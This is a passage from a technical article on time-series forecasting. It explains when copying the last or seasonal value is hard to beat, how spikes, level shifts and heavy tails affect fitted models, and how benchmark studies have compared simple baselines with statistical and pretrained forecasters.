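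If the jump is large, one more observation usually shows whether it was a spike or a level shift. A forecast that uses the median of the last three values moves to the new level only after a second observation there. It misses a spike once and a level shift twice, so its total squared errors are $S^2$ and $2S^2$, the reverse of the last-value forecast's. It also has no fitted parameters.

### Both kinds at every step

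The local-level model gives a series both kinds of shock at every step. A level $\mu_t$ follows a random walk, and the forecaster sees it only through noise:

$$y_t=\mu_t+\varepsilon_t, \qquad \mu_{t+1}=\mu_t+\eta_t$$

Each $\eta_t$ changes the level permanently, while each $\varepsilon_t$ affects only one observation. Let $\sigma^2$ now be the variance of $\varepsilon_t$, and let $q$ be the variance of $\eta_t$ divided by $\sigma^2$. At $q=0$ the level never moves, and as $q$ grows the series approaches a pure random walk.

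According to QuantEcon's open lectures on economics, Milton Friedman assumed in 1956 that consumers forecast their income by exponential smoothing. In 1960 John Muth worked backwards to find a series for which this method would be the best linear forecast, and arrived at the model, a random walk plus noise. For this model, the same flat forecast is best at every horizon.

Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, gives the best weight in closed form. With

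$$P=\frac{q+\sqrt{q^2+4q}}{2}$$

the best weight is $P/(1+P)$, and the expected squared error one step ahead is $(1+P)\sigma^2$. The last-value forecast's error consists of one level change, the new noise and the old noise that it copied, so its expected square is $(2+q)\sigma^2$.

| $q$ | Best weight | Last-value error above the best | Error at weight 0.2 above the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 53% | 1% |
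| 1 | 0.62 | 15% | 49% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.7% | 142% |

The last-value forecast is hard to beat when $q$ is 10. A fitted model that recovers the best weight gains less than 1 percent over it, and estimation error can easily cancel that gain. When $q$ is 0.1, the last-value forecast is a weak baseline, and a model can beat it by a wide margin just by averaging past values. A smoothing weight of 0.2 does better than the last-value forecast only when $q$ is below 0.5.

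The expected squared error of smoothing at any weight is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{2}{2-w}+\frac{q}{w(2-w)}\right)$$

At $w=0.2$ the two fractions are $1.11$ and $2.78q$, the totals from the one-shock table. The formula needs only uncorrelated shocks with finite variance, so if $q$ stays the same, replacing normal noise with heavy-tailed noise changes neither the best weight nor any percentage in the table. With normal noise no forecast beats smoothing at the best weight, but with heavy tails a nonlinear rule can, for example by giving less weight to a huge surprise when most huge surprises on that series have been spikes.

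The last-value forecast's relative disadvantage shrinks at longer horizons, because the error from copying one old observation's noise stays the same while the unavoidable error grows. At $q=0.1$, its squared error is 53 percent above that of the best forecast one step ahead and 27 percent above it 14 steps ahead.

$q$ need not stay constant. Shephard's model lets it change over time, and he applied the model to quarterly US inflation. He converts the weight into a life span, the number of periods after which an observation has about a tenth of its original weight. With a life span near zero, the best forecast is roughly the last value, and with a life span of 20, it is roughly the average of the last 20 periods. A baseline can therefore forecast well in one decade of a series and poorly in the next.

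### Whether extremes ruin a fitted model

Extreme values have a lot of influence on any model trained on squared error. If 99 observations lie near 50 and one is 1,050, their mean, which minimizes squared error, is about 60, while their median is still about 50.

With Student-t noise at 3 degrees of freedom, the mean of $n$ observations has a variance of $3.0/n$ and the median about $1.85/n$. For normal noise with variance 1, the median has the higher variance, $1.57/n$ against $1/n$. The two are equally precise somewhere between 4 and 5 degrees of freedom. Cook (2009) notes in *Example of efficiency for mean vs. median* that at 1 degree of freedom (the Cauchy distribution) the mean does not converge however many observations it averages, while the median does.

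This is not a strong argument for copying. The noise has a variance of 3, and estimating the mean raises the expected squared forecast error by a factor of $1+1/n$, as with normal noise. With 20 observations, the expected squared error is 3.15 for a forecast from the mean, about 3.09 for one from the median, and 6 for the last-value forecast. Compared with the mean, the median reduces the error by about 2 percent and the last value nearly doubles it. Similarly, in large samples, the shape of the noise barely changes the squared error of a least-squares estimate of an autoregressive coefficient $\varphi$, as long as the variance is finite.

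Heavy tails can make copying the last value a worse forecast when the noise doesn't carry over to later values. On a series with a constant level, the last-value forecast's mean absolute error is 1.41 times that of forecasting the true level if the noise is normal. With Student-t noise at 3 degrees of freedom, the ratio is 1.50, because each extreme value causes a large error when it occurs and another when it is copied into the next forecast.

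Slightly heavy tails may not be worth modelling. In *The exact amount of t-ness that the normal model can tolerate*, Hjort (2026) compares normal and Student-t models fitted to data from a t distribution. For estimates of anything beyond the centre, such as the spread, the normal model is more precise if the degrees of freedom are at least $1.458\sqrt n$, or about 15 for 100 observations, because the t model has an extra parameter to estimate. Three degrees of freedom is far below that threshold.

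Some noise is so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite. The probability of a value larger than $x$ falls off like $x^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below 2, and a smaller $\alpha$ means heavier tails. Even with such noise, Hannan and Kanter proved in 1977, the least-squares coefficients of an autoregression converge to the true ones at a rate close to $n^{1/\alpha}$, which is faster than the usual $\sqrt n$. Yohai and Maronna (1977), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Least-Squares Estimates for Autoregressive Processes with Infinite Variances*, showed that for symmetric noise the error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, under conditions so weak that the noise need not have a mean.

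A large shock can make $\varphi$ easier to estimate, because it appears once as an error and then many times as a predictor. With $\varphi=0.8$, ordinary noise of size 1 and a shock of 100, the next values are about 80, 64 and 51. The noise is tiny beside these values, so each gives a precise estimate of $\varphi$, and together they determine it to within about 0.01. A hundred ordinary observations give a standard error of 0.06.

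Davis and Resnick (1986), in *Limit Theory for the Sample Covariance and Correlation Functions of Moving Averages*, showed that the least-squares error in large samples has a heavy-tailed distribution, so most estimates are very close and a few are not. Andrews, Calder and Davis (2009), in *Maximum likelihood estimation for α-stable autoregressive processes*, give the precise rate for least squares as $(n/\ln n)^{1/\alpha}$. With 1,000 observations, this rate is 145 at $\alpha=1$ and 28 at $\alpha=1.5$, compared with 32 for $\sqrt n$. Because of the logarithm, the rate at $\alpha=1.5$ overtakes $\sqrt n$ only after about 5,500 observations. These figures leave out the constants, so they compare only how fast the errors shrink.

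Training on absolute error, or on the correct noise distribution, reaches the full rate of $n^{1/\alpha}$, which is 100 in the second example, but a weighted version of absolute-error training falls back to $\sqrt n$. Routinely trimming outliers before fitting is therefore risky. If the extremes are genuine shocks that propagate through the series, they are its most informative observations.

The level is harder to estimate than the coefficients. With $\alpha=1.5$, the error of a sample mean shrinks only like $n^{-1/3}$, so 1,000 observations reduce it by a factor of 10, compared with 32 under finite variance. *Rate of convergence of centred estimates of autoregressive parameters for infinite variance autoregressions* (Knight, 1987) proves that subtracting the sample mean first leaves the fast rate for the coefficients nearly intact if $\alpha$ is at least 1 and slows it if $\alpha$ is smaller.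 *Limit theory for an AR(1) model with intercept and a possible infinite variance* (Liu and Liu, 2018) shows that infinite variance also changes the convergence rate when the model fits an intercept. A model that reverts to an estimated mean can therefore have an accurate $\varphi$ and still revert to the wrong level. A median or another robust estimate of the level avoids most of this problem if the noise is symmetric.

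**Spikes on top of the series.** All these results assume that the shock enters the autoregression and decays through it. A spike that is only added to the observed value, such as a meter fault, does not carry over to later values. An ordinary value right after a spike of 100 pulls the least-squares estimate of $\varphi$ toward zero. *Robust estimators of AR models a comparison* (1998) distinguishes the two cases as innovation outliers and additive outliers, and notes that least squares remains consistent under innovation outliers.

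A much smaller spike is enough to make the fitted model less accurate than the last-value forecast. In a series of 100 observations with $\varphi=0.8$ and noise variance 1, the squared values add up to about 278. A single bad reading with a spike of 10 adds another 100 to that sum but nothing systematic to the products of neighbouring values, so the estimate of $\varphi$ drops to about $0.8\times278/378=0.59$. The fitted model's one-step squared error is then at least 12 percent above the minimum, compared with about 1 percent without the spike and 11 percent for the last-value forecast.

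In *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models*, Ledolter calls the increase in forecast error from a spike rather small as long as the spike isn't close to the forecast origin. This is fair in general, but many comparisons with simple baselines are decided by margins this small. He also found that spikes strongly affect the width of prediction intervals. One spike of ten standard deviations in 100 observations doubles the estimated variance and makes the intervals about 40 percent wider.

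Near the origin, a spike harms the forecast directly, because the model carries part of it forward. With $\varphi=0.8$ the forecast includes 80 percent of the spike, so the model does only a little better than the copy. In *Forecasting time series with outliers* (1993), Chen and Liu conclude that statistical procedures often can't identify the type of an outlier this close to the origin, which they see as a reason to combine forecasts with human judgement. For example, a person may know that the power station is back on line when the series doesn't show it.

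Lasting shocks hurt a fitted model's forecasts more than old spikes do. Trivez (1995), in *Level shifts, temporary changes and forecasting*, found that leaving level shifts and temporary changes untreated considerably increases ARIMA forecast errors. The size of the increase depends on the process and on how long ago the shock occurred. So the common claim holds for spikes that are errors added to the series, for estimated means when the variance is infinite, and for level shifts, but not for shocks that pass through an autoregression, even very extreme ones.

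### Telling them apart in data

The simplest check uses first differences, the changes from each value to the next. A spike produces a large rise followed at once by a large fall, so neighbouring changes tend to have opposite signs. A level shift produces a single change with nothing after it. In the local-level model, as Koopman (2016), in *Local Level Model*, shows, the correlation between one change and the next is

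$$\rho_1=-\frac{1}{q+2}$$

which is zero for a random walk and $-0.5$ when every shock passes. Solving for $q$ gives $q=-1/\rho_1-2$. A correlation of $-0.08$ means that $q$ is about 10 and the last value is close to the best forecast. A correlation of $-0.48$ means that $q$ is about 0.1 and smoothing will beat it easily. If the correlation is clearly positive or below $-0.5$, the local-level model doesn't fit, perhaps because the series has momentum or a seasonal pattern.

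The estimate of $q$ is rough. With 100 observations and a sample correlation of $-0.33$, the margin of error is about 0.17 either way, so $q$ could be anywhere from 0 to about 4. The last-value forecast has twice the best possible squared error when $q$ is 0 and is within 3 or 4 percent of the best when $q$ is about 4.

When the tails are so heavy that both kinds of shock in a local-level series have infinite variance, the sample correlation of the first differences doesn't settle on a fixed number as the data grow. The differences are then a sum of two independent moving averages with infinite variance, a case that *Sample correlations of infinite variance time series models* (Cohen, Resnick and Samorodnitsky, 1998) covers. The paper's theorem, applied to these differences, gives a limit of $-1/(R+2)$, where $R$ is random and takes the place of $q$. The sample correlation therefore depends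 on which kind of shock has supplied the largest values so far. In the paper's simulations, nine series of 10,000 observations from the same process had visibly different correlations.

They suggest no cure, but they do offer a good diagnostic, which is to split the series into three parts and compute the correlation in each. They report that every real heavy-tailed dataset they knew of gave unstable correlations across such parts. If the three correlations differ, it is safer to run the comparison against both the last-value forecast and a smoothed one than to rely on a single estimate of $q$.

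The large jumps in a series may last even when its ordinary noise fades, so it also helps to examine them separately. For each large jump, one can measure how far the series still is from its earlier level a few steps later and divide that distance by the size of the jump. A ratio near 1 indicates a level shift, and a ratio near 0 indicates a spike. To judge which jumps are large, Chen and Liu suggest measuring the ordinary spread as 1.483 times the median absolute deviation, because extremes inflate the usual standard deviation. The average of the ratios, weighted by squared jump size, is then the $w$ in the rule $2w/(1+w)$.

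López-de-Lacalle's *Detection of Outliers in Time Series* documents an R package that automates the search. It is based on Chen and Liu's procedure, which alternates between flagging outliers and refitting the model until no new ones appear. The package also looks for level shifts that affect only one season. In a rolling-origin evaluation, the search has to run again at every origin, using only the data available by then. A label such as "spike" depends on what happened after the jump, so cleaning the whole series once before the test puts future information into the model's inputs.

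## Where simple baselines have won and where they have lost

If the arithmetic so far is right, copying a past value should be hard to beat on series whose changes are unpredictable, such as exchange rates, and easy to beat on series with a pattern that repeats often enough for a model to average over the repeats. Published comparisons mostly match this, but many include only one simple baseline, and it is sometimes the wrong one for the data.

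### Exchange rates

The economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff published the best-known result in 1983. They tested the leading economic models of exchange rates, which explain a currency's value through money supplies, incomes, interest rates and trade balances. The models forecast the dollar's rates against the pound, the mark, the yen and a trade-weighted average of currencies, up to twelve months ahead. Meese and Rogoff re-estimated the models every month and compared their RMSE with that of the last-value forecast. They gave the models the actual future values of the explanatory variables, which no real forecaster would have. The models still did no better than repeating the current rate, a result economists call the Meese–Rogoff puzzle.

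Estimation error may partly explain why the exchange-rate models did no better than the last-value forecast. The major currencies had floated only since 1973, so the first forecasts, for late 1976, relied on less than four years of monthly data. Charles Engel and Kenneth West offered a deeper explanation in 2005. Suppose that an exchange rate reflects what the market expects of money supplies and incomes far into the future, and that those variables drift with no fixed level to return to. Today's rate then includes most of what anyone can predict, and it moves almost like a random walk even if the economic model behind it is correct. A tie with the last-value forecast therefore doesn't show that the model is wrong about what drives currencies.

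In 2013 Barbara Rossi reviewed thirty years of follow-up work and concluded that whether exchange rates are predictable depends on the predictor, horizon, sample period, model and evaluation method. Researchers have tried so many combinations of these that some of the models that beat a baseline probably did so by luck. Successes were most common with linear models that had few estimated parameters. Their predictors were usually net foreign assets or the variables in a Taylor rule, a formula that sets a central bank's interest rate from inflation and output. The hardest baseline to beat was the last-value forecast without drift.

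Newer methods haven't changed the result much. *Mind the naive forecast!* (2025) tested eight methods, ranging from ARIMA and exponential smoothing to LSTMs, a transformer and XGBoost. None consistently beat the last-value forecast on two datasets of exchange rates and stock prices. The machine-learning models also lost more accuracy on the volatile series than the statistical models did, as one would expect if estimation error is the main problem. On macroeconomic price indices, many of the methods beat the last-value forecast significantly. Inflation this month is a good guide to inflation next month, but the last-value forecast assumes prices won't change.

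### Returns and spreads in financial markets

Most studies of shares and bonds forecast returns, meaning percentage changes, so price baselines have to be restated as return forecasts. A last-value forecast of a price is a forecast of zero return. The historical mean of returns corresponds to the drift forecast of the price, if both are in logarithms. Copying the last return is a different and much worse forecast. Returns are almost unrelated from one period to the next, so copying them roughly doubles the squared error.

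The Office of Financial Research compared about a dozen forecasting methods, grouped into families, using the historical mean as its benchmark. The study covers 25 datasets from seven asset classes and from measures of funding stress and bank health. In the underlying working paper, *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets*, Jeremiah Bejarano and colleagues describe cleaning each dataset by the rules of the standard academic paper for that market. This matters because two teams that clean the same raw prices differently can rank the same methods differently.

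On the twelve datasets of returns, the historical mean had a median MASE of 0.746. A score below 1 is easy to get on returns because MASE divides by the error from copying an earlier value, which is large for such data. If returns are independent and normally distributed, any forecast close to their true mean scores about $1/\sqrt{2}=0.71$.

The deep-learning models scored 0.726 on absolute error, slightly better than the mean. They did worse on squared error, where their average R² of −0.258 means an error 26 percent higher than the mean's. The median R² was close to zero, so a few large failures probably produced most of that gap. The models therefore clearly failed to improve on the mean in squared error, but the evidence is less clear for absolute error.

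The large gains on basis spreads are harder to interpret. The median MASE was 0.492 for deep-learning models, 0.691 for classical models and 1.784 for the historical mean, but the mean is a weak baseline for a series that drifts slowly. If a series reverts to its mean with $\varphi=0.99$, copying its last value twelve steps ahead gives an R² of 0.77 against the true mean, and the best possible forecast gives 0.79. The study's median R² of 0.624 for deep learning therefore doesn't prove that the models would beat a last-value forecast, which the published table doesn't include. The low MASE suggests they would, since their errors were about half as large as the errors from copying past values in the earlier data. The Office attributes the gains to recurring structure, such as funding pressure at the end of each quarter, which a last-value forecast would miss.

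*Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) tested released pretrained forecasters on daily excess returns (returns above the risk-free interest rate) from markets around the world. They did poorly without further training, while models that the researchers pretrained from scratch on financial data did better. Results on simulated data were similar. *FinStressTS* (Sun, Koa and colleagues, 2026) generated financial series with changing volatility, heavy tails and jumps. Neural models often needed more data to match simple baselines, and their larger gains came mainly where they had to learn hidden regimes or complicated distributions.

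### Forecasting competitions

In a forecasting competition, the organisers withhold the test data so that entrants can't tune their models to it. Spyros Makridakis has run the best-known of these, the M competitions. Their usual benchmark is Naive2, which removes the seasonal pattern from a time series, repeats the last adjusted value and restores the pattern. Because it estimates seasonal factors, it is slightly more complex than a shifted baseline.

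The M3 competition, which Makridakis and Michèle Hibon reported in 2000, compared 24 methods on 3,003 series, mostly from business and economics. Theta was the most accurate, with an average percentage error of 13.0 against 15.5 for Naive2. Hyndman and Baki Billah later showed that Theta amounts to exponential smoothing plus a drift of half the fitted trend. So a very small fitted model beat the baseline, and Makridakis and Hibon concluded that more complex methods were not necessarily more accurate.

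The M4 forecasting competition, held in 2018, had 100,000 series. Its main score, the OWA, averages two error ratios against Naive2, so Naive2 scores 1 and lower is better. The organisers also included a stronger benchmark, Comb, which averages three kinds of exponential smoothing. Of 49 entries, 17 did at least as well as Comb. The winner, Slawek Smyl's hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, scored 0.821 against 0.898 for Comb. The six pure machine-learning entries all lost to Comb, and only one of them beat Naive2.

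Ebrahim and colleagues recently rescored the ten best M4 entries beside current models, on 1,000 of the monthly series with long histories.

| Method | OWA | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| FFORMA, a weighted average of classical methods (M4 second place) | 0.831 | 0.889 |
| Smyl's hybrid (M4 winner) | 0.848 | 0.907 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 | 0.929 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.891 | 0.939 |
| Theta | 0.926 | 1.006 |
| Naive2 | 1.000 | 1.092 |
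| Seasonal-naive | 1.161 | 1.306 |

Without any training on the individual series, TimesFM-3 matched the entries that finished fifth to seventh in 2018. Its training collection may have included M4 data, which could have helped it. Its absolute error was 29 percent below that of the seasonal-naive forecast but only 15 percent below that of Naive2. Comparing it only with the seasonal-naive forecast would therefore roughly double the apparent gain.

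Ebrahim and colleagues also cut the M4 histories to the last 24 months. TimesFM-3 then scored a MASE of 1.046, AutoETS 1.129 and the seasonal-naive forecast 1.306. On their simulated seasonal data of the same length, by contrast, AutoETS did much worse than the seasonal-naive forecast. The real M4 series have stronger trends than the simulated ones, so copying last year's value produces larger errors.

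The M5 competition in 2020 used 42,840 series of daily unit sales at Walmart, ranging from single products in single stores to the whole company. Of 5,507 teams, 48.4 percent beat the last-value forecast and 35.8 percent beat the seasonal-naive forecast. Only 7.5 percent beat the best benchmark, which applied exponential smoothing to each product's sales in each store and added up the forecasts. Many of these teams were hobbyists, so the shares are better evidence of how easily modelling goes wrong than of what good modelling can achieve. The winner's error was 22 percent below the best benchmark's. The winner fitted the same models to many products at once, which reduces estimation error by drawing on thousands of series.

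In M6, which ran from 2022 to 2023, teams forecast how 100 shares and exchange-traded funds would rank by return over each of twelve four-week periods. The benchmark gave every asset an equal chance of landing in each fifth of the ranking. Fewer than one team in four beat it over the whole year, and the best team improved on its score by only about 2 percent. Like the zero-return forecast, this benchmark assumes that nothing is predictable, though it isn't a shifted baseline.

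### Long-horizon benchmarks in machine learning

Around 2021, machine-learning researchers began to publish transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, for forecasts hundreds of steps ahead. They tested these models on nine public datasets and compared them with each other and with models that forecast one step at a time. Errors build up quickly in the one-step models because each forecast is fed back in as an input.

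*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared five transformers with two much simpler methods. One was a family of one-layer linear models, including DLinear, that forecast each future value directly as a weighted sum of past values. The other was the last-value forecast, called Repeat in the paper. FEDformer was generally the strongest of the transformers. The table gives mean squared errors 96 steps ahead.

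| Dataset | Last-value | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates, daily | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.148 |
| Weather, every 10 minutes | 0.259 | 0.176 | 0.217 |
| Transformer temperatures (ETTh2), hourly | 0.432 | 0.289 | 0.346 |
| Electricity use, hourly | 1.588 | 0.140 | 0.193 |
| Road traffic, hourly | 2.723 | 0.410 | 0.587 |

On exchange rates, the last-value forecast beat every transformer at all four horizons. Its squared error was 45 percent below FEDformer's at 96 steps and 31 percent below at 720. DLinear had a clearly lower squared error than the last-value forecast only at 720 steps (0.643 against 0.823), and its absolute error was slightly higher at the three shorter horizons. DLinear's win at 720 steps is weak evidence if the test set is the last fifth of the 7,588 days, as is usual for this dataset, because that period holds only two non-overlapping 720-step windows.

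The choice of error measure also affects the result on the weather data. The last-value forecast lost to FEDformer on squared error, but it had lower absolute error than all five transformers at every horizon. The linear models beat the last-value forecast on both measures.

An experiment in the same paper helps to explain the failure on exchange rates. Zeng and colleagues shuffled the order of the input values before the models read them. On exchange rates, the errors of three transformers changed by about 0.1 percent on average, while the linear model's error rose by 27 percent. The transformers therefore can't be making much use of which value came last, though the last value is the one that matters on a series close to a random walk.

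The last-value forecast was a poor baseline for electricity and traffic. It repeats the last observed hour's value through day and night, so its squared error on electricity was 11 times DLinear's. A seasonal-naive forecast would have been a much better test, but the paper's main table doesn't include one. Zeng and colleagues also gave the linear models 336 past values by default and the transformers 96, saying that the transformers tended to overfit longer inputs.

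The field kept using the same datasets. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking SOTA*, argue that most of these datasets have such strong and stable cycles that success on them proves little. They fitted a plain autoregression, a method from the 1950s, to four datasets of electricity-transformer temperatures. On the first, ETTh1, its mean squared error averaged 0.396 over four horizons. PatchTST averaged 0.507, and an early version of TimesFM, without training on the data, averaged 0.479. SparseTSF, a network with under a thousand parameters, averaged 0.394.

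The autoregression wasn't the best model everywhere. On ETTm1, which has readings every 15 minutes, its error at 720 steps was 0.426, compared with 0.393 for the best small pretrained network. Saqur and colleagues also took most of the rivals' scores from other papers, which may have used different input lengths. Such differences can change scores substantially. SparseTSF's published scores on ETTh2 average 0.300, but they averaged 0.345 when Saqur and colleagues reran the model. The autoregression scored 0.340, clearly worse than the published version and about level with the rerun. The reported leads of new models are often much smaller than this gap.

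Autoregression is a fitted model, so these results show that small fitted models can match large ones on periodic data, but not that copying past values can. Saqur and colleagues recommend that every study include a shifted baseline, but their table doesn't include one.

### Broad benchmarks where pretrained forecasters win

Pretrained forecasters do much better on wide collections of everyday series. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from 96 datasets, and the largest groups are energy, retail and cloud computing. Each task has up to 20 rolling origins and one horizon suited to its use, such as 168 hours for energy demand. The skill score in the table is based on the geometric mean of the error ratios against the seasonal-naive forecast. The win rate is the probability that a method beats another randomly chosen method on a randomly chosen task.

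| Method | Skill score (MASE) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 35.5% | 88.1% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 30.2% | 75.1% |
| TiRex | 30.0% | 76.9% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 26.5% | 60.8% |
| Ensemble of four statistical models | 15.7% | 48.5% |
| Seasonal-naive | 0% | 21.0% |

Chronos-2's typical error was therefore about 0.65 times that of the seasonal-naive forecast. When Shchur and colleagues scored forecasts of the whole range of outcomes, its skill score rose to 47.3 percent. Its median time was 0.8 seconds per 100 series, compared with about 149 seconds for the statistical ensemble.

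Most of the authors work at Amazon, which develops Chronos-2, but the design has several safeguards. Where a network's training data overlapped with a task, they replaced its score with that of Chronos-Bolt. The statistical ensemble failed on 11 tasks, often because of a six-hour time limit, and was given the seasonal-naive score on those tasks. Even if it had done as well on them as on the others, its skill score would have been only about 17.5 percent. The seasonal-naive forecast still beat a randomly chosen rival about one time in five, so a strong average doesn't guarantee a win on any particular series.

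GIFT-Eval, Salesforce's public benchmark of 97 tasks from 55 datasets, gives similar results. On its leaderboard, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 had errors about 30 percent lower than the seasonal-naive forecast. However, five openly released pretrained forecasters did worse than it, so pretraining does not guarantee a better forecast either. In *TimesFM-3*, Google Research's announcement of the newest network, Ayush Jain and Rajat Sen report that it ranks first among pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and a third benchmark, TIME.

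*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* shows more clearly where copying wins, because it gives results for each of 30 datasets. Nicholas Tan Jerome and Frank Simon compared six pretrained networks with four simpler methods: the seasonal-naive forecast, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and XGBoost. The best pretrained network beat the best simpler method on 18 datasets. The seasonal-naive forecast had the lowest error of all ten methods on four datasets. The next table shows the seven datasets on which it was the best of the simpler methods.

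| Dataset | Seasonal-naive MASE | Best pretrained MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Tourism, monthly | 1.108 | 1.364 |
| Solar power, every 10 minutes | 1.133 | 1.339 |
| Weather, every 10 minutes | 0.963 | 1.061 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 1.615 | 1.742 |
| Electricity use, hourly | 0.454 | 0.369 |
| Transformer temperatures (ETTm2), every 15 minutes | 1.239 | 0.824 |
| Road traffic, hourly | 0.698 | 0.429 |

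On electricity use, the pretrained network's error was only 19 percent lower than the seasonal-naive forecast's, a much smaller gap than in Zeng and colleagues' table. The horizons and error measures differ, but the gap is smaller mostly because the seasonal-naive forecast copies the matching hour. Across all 30 datasets, the seasonal-naive forecast had an average MASE of 1.41, better than ARIMA at 1.64, exponential smoothing at 1.71 and XGBoost at 2.43. The study limited ARIMA and exponential smoothing to the latest 200 observations and to seasons of at most 24 steps, so neither could model a daily cycle in 15-minute data. It also used at most five test windows per dataset, which makes a gap like the 8 percent on exchange rates unreliable.

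Tan Jerome and Simon expected simple methods to catch up fastest on noisy series and found the opposite. They measured noise as the standard deviation of the changes divided by the standard deviation of the series itself. On six datasets, a simple method needed at most 5 percent of the training data to win. The median noise ratio of these datasets was 0.05, against 0.25 for those where pretrained networks always won. This fits the theory under their definition of noise. A ratio of 0.05 implies a correlation of about 0.999 between neighbouring values, so the series is almost a random walk and looks smooth on a chart. A series that jumps around a fixed level has a high ratio, and copying its last value gives a poor forecast. The researchers warn that they found the pattern in the same data they would need to test it on.

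### TimesFM-3 against classical models

Public benchmarks may include series that a pretrained network saw in training, so Ebrahim and colleagues simulated their own from nine processes. These included stable and trending ARIMA series, seasonal series, a level shift, growth that flattens out and intermittent demand, which is zero in most periods. They simulated 200 series for each process at each of four lengths, or 7,200 series in 36 settings, and every method forecast 12 steps ahead. The seasonal-naive forecast used the true 12-month season on seasonal series and repeated the last value on the rest. The table gives each method's error divided by the lowest error in the same setting.

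| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 |
| AutoETS | 1.19 | 3.50 |
| Seasonal-naive or last-value | 1.20 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 |

In a typical setting, copying the last value forward was about as good as AutoETS and Theta. It failed badly on steep growth, where the last value is always too low. TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 settings, AutoARIMA in 10 and the copy in 4. TimesFM-3 was unusually reliable for a pretrained network. The worst ratios of four others, including Chronos-2, ranged from 2.18 to 3.06, and only TimesFM-2.5's was better than AutoARIMA's, by a slight margin.

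The copy did best on a seasonal ARIMA process whose pattern drifts from year to year, where it beat TimesFM-3 at all four lengths, with a MASE of 1.005 to 1.053 against 1.124 to 1.321. With at least four years of data, AutoARIMA beat both, with an error 21 to 24 percent below TimesFM-3's. The copy did well partly because it was given the 12-month season. In a variant where the classical methods had to test for seasonality first, two years of data were too short for the test, and the copy's error on this kind of process rose from 1.09 to 4.26.

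Extreme values didn't make copying past values the better choice. Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the experiment with random parameters, then added heavy-tailed noise, outliers or both. TimesFM-3 was best in 14 of 36 settings with normal noise, 15 with heavy tails, 16 with outliers and 19 with both. The researchers added outliers only to the history, not to the test values, so the settings with outliers put the last-value forecast at a disadvantage against forecasters that ignore a recent spike.

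Repeating the last value won by a wide margin at long horizons on one process. When the researchers extended the forecasts to 48 steps, the growth series with 200 observations had already flattened near 200. TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128, TimesFM-2.5 to 98 and Chronos-2 to 146. Their MASEs were 8.37, 12.22 and 5.30, against 1.11 for repeating the last value and 2.51 for AutoARIMA. The researchers could not explain why all three networks forecast a decline.

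On simulated intermittent demand, simple forecasts were at least as good as TimesFM-3, but the best one depended on the error measure. Forecasting zero every time gave the lowest absolute error, 0.67 to 0.72 against 0.68 to 0.78 for TimesFM-3, though a shop that used this forecast to order stock would never order any. The mean of the history had a lower squared error than TimesFM-3, 0.69 to 0.74 against 0.77 to 0.81. The simulated demand was independent from one period to the next, which suits forecasts built from the whole history.

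To test on real data that the networks could not have memorised, Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 monthly US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026. AutoARIMA had the lowest MASE, 0.540, and TimesFM-3 scored 0.607. TimesFM-3 was significantly better than the seasonal-naive forecast but not significantly different from the fitted classical models. A few series raised its average MASE because it extended recent movements, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates, too far.

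### The results by type of series

The second column lists the strongest simple baseline that the studies above tested, which may not be the strongest possible one.

| Type of series | Strongest simple baseline | Do fitted or pretrained models beat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | Last-value | Not consistently |
| Share and other asset returns | Zero or historical-mean return | Rarely, and not by squared error |
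| Basis spreads | Historical mean | Yes, by a wide margin, but the Office's published table has no last-value forecast |
| Price indices and other macroeconomic series | Last-value or seasonal-naive | Usually |
| Monthly business and economic series (M4) | Naive2 | Yes, by up to 17 percent |
| Daily retail sales (M5) | Exponential smoothing by product and store | Yes for the best 7.5 percent of teams, by up to 22 percent |
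| Hourly electricity use and road traffic | Seasonal-naive | Yes, by 19 and 39 percent |
| Weather and solar power every 10 minutes | Seasonal-naive | Not the pretrained networks, on few test windows |
| Seasonal series with only two years of monthly data | Seasonal-naive | Yes on M4, but only level with it or worse on simulated data |
| Growth that has flattened, 48 steps ahead | Last-value | No |
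| Intermittent demand | Zero for absolute error, historical mean for squared error | No, on simulated data |
| Mixed everyday series (fev-bench) | Seasonal-naive | Yes, by about 35 percent for the best network |

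## Choosing the strongest simple baseline for the series

A gain over a weak baseline shows little, and the last value is a weak baseline for hourly electricity use. According to Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, weather forecasters generally agree that the reference should be the most accurate naive method, though they often do otherwise in practice. Finding that method takes five steps.

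1. Plot the series and look for a trend, a repeating cycle and lasting jumps.
2. Remove any trend and cycle, then compute the autocorrelation at the horizon, which is the correlation between values that many steps apart.
3. List the simple forecasts that suit what the first two steps showed.
4. Run all of them from rolling origins on data from before the test period.
5. Keep the one with the lowest average error at each horizon, and fix that choice before scoring any model on the test data.

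| What the series shows | Forecasts to try |
|---|---|
| It wanders, with no level to return to | Last value, drift |
| It fluctuates around a fixed level | Historical mean, blend of mean and last value |
| Its level moves slowly under a lot of noise | Exponential smoothing, last value |
| It repeats a cycle | Seasonal-naive, average of the same season in past cycles |
| It grows or shrinks steadily | Drift, or seasonal-naive plus one season's growth |

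### Last value, mean or a blend

Suppose a series is stationary, which here means that it fluctuates around a constant mean $\mu$ with a constant variance $v$, and that values $h$ steps apart always have the same correlation $r$. A forecast of the mean has an expected squared error of $v$. The last-value forecast misses by the difference between two values of the series, so its expected squared error is

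$$E(y_{T+h}-y_T)^2 = v+v-2rv = 2(1-r)\,v$$

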